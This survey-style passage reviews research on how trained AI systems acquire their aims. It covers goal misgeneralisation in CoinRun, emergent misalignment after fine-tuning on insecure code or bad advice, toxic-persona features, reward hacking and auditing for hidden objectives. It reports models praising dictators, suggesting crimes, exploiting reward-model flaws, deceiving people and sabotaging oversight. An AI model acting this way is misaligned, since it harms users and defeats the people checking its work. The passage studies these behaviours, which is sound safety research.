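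*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* makes a more optimistic argument about systems that only imitate humans. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that accurately imitates humans would be very unlikely to do either. The argument doesn't require anyone to locate human values inside the system, but it does depend on whom the system imitates, and human writing includes many fictional AIs that deceive people and seize power. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed viewing AI assistants as personas that draw on characters from the training text, and suggested adding better examples of AI characters to that text.

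Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from imitation, because it rewards a model for results whether or not a human would have acted that way. It probably wouldn't erase the model's concept of human values, which remains useful for predicting users and raters. But it can strengthen other motives until this concept has little influence on what the model does. During long training on automatically scored tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, most episodes give the model no reason to use this concept, and a flawed test sometimes rewards it for acting against what people value.

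## Evidence from training experiments

A model trained on human writing can represent honesty, malice, approval and reward. Researchers can test which of these become aims by training a system on tasks where two aims earn the same reward, then putting it in a situation where they conflict. A prior built from concepts predicts that the system will usually follow the aim with the shorter description in terms of the concepts it already has.

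### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

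An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slightly more varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin after training in which just 2% of levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level. In both cases, the agents learned to distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the end" after training that included levels where the two differed.

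In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a maze earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, so training didn't distinguish the objective of reaching yellow things from that of reaching lines. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A prior based only on length can't predict this choice, because "yellow" and "line" are each a single concept. Some other factor must have determined it, such as how strongly the network responds to colour.

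The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but its critic learned to value being at the end wall, and the part that chose actions learned to go right. The critic gave its highest scores to positions at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on those scores. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's score typically peaked just before the wall.

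These agents had no separate world model for predicting the results of their actions, so the argument about planners doesn't apply to them. They also started with random weights and learned their concepts and aims together. To test whether training builds aims out of existing concepts, researchers need a system that already has the concepts, as language models do.

### Insecure code and general malice

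In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

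Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers selected the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

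Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, they fine-tuned models on secure code, and the models did not become malicious. In the second, they used nearly the same insecure code as before, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. These models mostly did not become malicious either, so the models must have been responding to what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

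A concept-based prior predicts roughly this result. "Be malicious" uses one concept, while "be malicious when writing code and helpful otherwise" uses three and a condition. At 50 bits per concept, the narrow rule is at least 100 bits longer. The 6,000 examples don't offset this, because both rules fit them equally well. In the security-course version, "be helpful" also fits the examples, so they don't favor malice.

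But this prediction depends on what the prior measures. The model already had a concept of insecure code, so it could have adopted the rule "write insecure code", which is as short as "be malicious", and stayed helpful on every other topic. If training favours the smallest change to a model's existing habits, narrow misbehaviour is the more natural prediction. The prior favours broad malice only if training favours a short description of the model's conduct as a whole. Most of GPT-4o's answers were also not misaligned, so it hadn't simply adopted malice as its objective.

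Later studies found the effect in many other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Training on bad advice in any one of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on good advice did not. When asked for ways to make quick money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

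Insecure code triggers the effect less reliably in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models may have a clearer concept of malice that training can strengthen, but they differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

### Bad characters inside the network

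Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's internal activity as it processed some of its pretraining data. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then tested each feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

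Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Since the autoencoder had learned this feature from pretraining data, fine-tuning probably strengthened something already there.

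Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice never produced more than 35%. They also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most, which almost never had such an effect.

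To learn where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So exposing a model to a concept is not enough to make that concept one of its aims. One possible reason is that nothing in a story about a villain connects the villain to the assistant.

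Some of these concepts form very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. They could extract directions for traits such as "evil" after 0.22% of pretraining, and those early directions could still steer the finished assistant. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

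### Whether broad misbehaviour is easier to learn

Under the prior, general malice should be easier to learn than malice confined to one topic. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). To produce a model that misbehaved only on the training topic, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other topics. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more stable when they disturbed the network. This is probably the best evidence that models tend to learn the broad concept in training.

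Reinforcement learning experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers in narrow fields, and training in several of these fields made it broadly misaligned. A reward number contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. Some of the rewarded models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

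Malicious behavior that is easy to induce in a model may also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, these models had already been trained extensively as helpful assistants, so the examples may only have restored their earlier behavior.

The order in which models learn fits the prior less well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the narrow skill appeared before broad misalignment, but malice should appear at least as early if it were the easiest way to fit the examples. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before they could detect any broad misalignment. They attribute the misalignment to training for too long, and found that stopping early usually avoided it. The narrow rule therefore seems to come first, even if further training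 favours the broad one.

#### After reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues found that training models to do this could cause broad misalignment even when the training data contained nothing harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on production training systems in which filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed.

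Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got a different result with real coding tasks. They found that reward hacking made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. This model may have learned a concept closer to "cheat the people checking the work" than to "be evil". A concept-based prior fits either result, which is a weakness, because nobody used it to predict which concept a given kind of training would strengthen.

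### Other explanations

Narrow fine-tuning may make a model misaligned by weakening its safety training, but this can't explain every case. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends an account of this kind, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that ordinary forgetting may contribute. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and had not been broadly malicious. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the standard version.

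Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour spreads from the training examples to similar questions. They used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the training examples. More distant questions tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

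The effect should not fade with distance in this way if fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character. Li and colleagues saw no such trend when they prompted a model to play such a character. Rewriting training examples in a different format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A prior based only on the concept of malice would not predict this drop.

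They also questioned whether all these models share one direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the medical one was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found partial overlap. Three locations in the network recurred across separately trained models, and activity at those locations was partly interchangeable.

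Askin and colleagues found that misbehaviour spreads more easily between topics than between kinds of task. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Together with the results on distance and format, this counts against a single concept of evil that applies everywhere. Concepts could still explain the spread, because Li and colleagues measured distance in the model's own representations. Fine-tuning may strengthen several overlapping concepts, such as "reckless adviser".

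### Changing the concepts before fine-tuning

The most direct test is to change which concepts a model has, fine-tune it, and see whether its aims change. Three studies from 2026 ran experiments close to this.

Nadaf came closest by blocking a concept during training. He first had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the wording of each response was identical, differences in the network's activity reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Largely the same few directions in that activity captured these differences across four unrelated fields, including code and sports.

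Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing those directions from its internal activity. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the original directions to a model without harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

This is good evidence that emergent misalignment uses something the model already has. But the blocked model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was trained on, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent bad characters, or made any harmful lesson hard to learn. The experiment used one model, and removing the directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Separate tests on the same model failed to reproduce the result of Betley and colleagues' key control, because insecure code produced no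 more misaligned answers than the same code presented as educational.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data instead. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one version they removed text about AI from the data, and for others they added synthetic documents about AI behaviour, which made up about 1% of the total. They then asked each model to take the role of an AI and choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

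| Pretraining data | Questions that matched the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI therefore strongly affect how a model predicts an AI will behave. Some of the benefit of the positive documents survived later training. However, when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, every model showed emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

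The concept-based account could still be right. Removing text about AI leaves plenty of text about human criminals and villains, so every version of the model probably had a concept of malice for fine-tuning to strengthen. The experiment varied which character the models associated with AI, and that association was easy to override.

Askin and colleagues had more control because they built an artificial language. Each task in it had two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They labelled one kind of answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was better. They trained a small network from scratch, taught it to prefer the aligned answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers to one task on one topic.

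For the hardest task, misaligned answers spread to other topics about 7% of the time when they made up 32.5% of the pretraining data, and about 15% of the time when they made up all of it. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% throughout, so earlier exposure had little effect. Because the comparison starts at 32.5%, it doesn't show what a network would do if it had never encountered misaligned answers.

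### Searching for an objective that researchers put there

Researchers can also train a model to hide a behaviour or objective, then measure how much a tool helps investigators uncover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes these experiments, which are called auditing games.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited other flaws it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This result is better evidence than emergent misalignment that training can build an aim from an existing concept, because the researchers supplied the concept themselves and the aim extended to new cases.

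Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse-autoencoder features, attempts to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only give the model inputs and read its outputs, and didn't find the objective. The sparse-autoencoder features helped, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show whether they could have found the objective from a list of the model's concepts alone.

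A larger test was less encouraging for tools that look inside models. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated models with various hidden behaviours. It made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was correct. The agent did best with tools that helped it question a model from outside. Its average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour.

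*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so some of the others may not have had much to find. *Would this change your answer?* warns that tools that can find planted behaviours may not work as well on behaviours that arise naturally.

### How well current tools read concepts

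Building a prior from an AI's concepts requires a list of those concepts. Sparse autoencoders can supply a long list of features, but not names for them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a person or another model has to label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A label that fits those inputs may not fit new data.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce descriptions in ordinary English instead. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that one network turns a piece of a model's internal activity into a written description, and a second network uses that description to approximate the original activity. Researchers train the two networks together, so the descriptions have to preserve the information needed to rebuild the activity.

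A description can pass this test by identifying the right activity without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which such descriptions identified the right piece of activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers were still better at extracting particular facts from the same activity. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test of whether the descriptions reveal information that a model can't or won't report when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

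The laboratories are cautious in their reports. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), Anthropic describes new variants of sparse autoencoders but asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes his team's move towards work it can judge by measurable success on safety tasks.

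Current tools can therefore find some concepts that affect behaviour, such as the toxic persona, but they can't provide a complete and reliable list. A description of a model's activity also doesn't show whether the model is pursuing a concept or only representing it. To find out, researchers still have to intervene on that activity, as they did with steering.

### Malice as a possible natural latent

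The concept of a malicious author might be a natural latent. Suppose the observables are one person's collected medical advice and collected code. The author's character would qualify if it explained how the two are related and could be worked out from either one. Nadaf suggests a similar reason for the directions he found: a person's traits show up across topics, so a model that predicts text benefits from a compact representation of the author. Presenting insecure code as material for a security course would break redundancy, because the code would no longer be evidence of malice.

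None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy. Li and colleagues' results suggest that mediation might fail, because misbehaviour spreads more easily between similar questions than a single trait would explain.

Even if both conditions held, the experiments would not show that every capable mind would discover the concepts of malice and helpfulness. The language models learned from human writing, directly or through other models, so their versions of these concepts could have come from human storytelling. The CoinRun agents learned without human text, and their aims were "go right" and "be at the wall".
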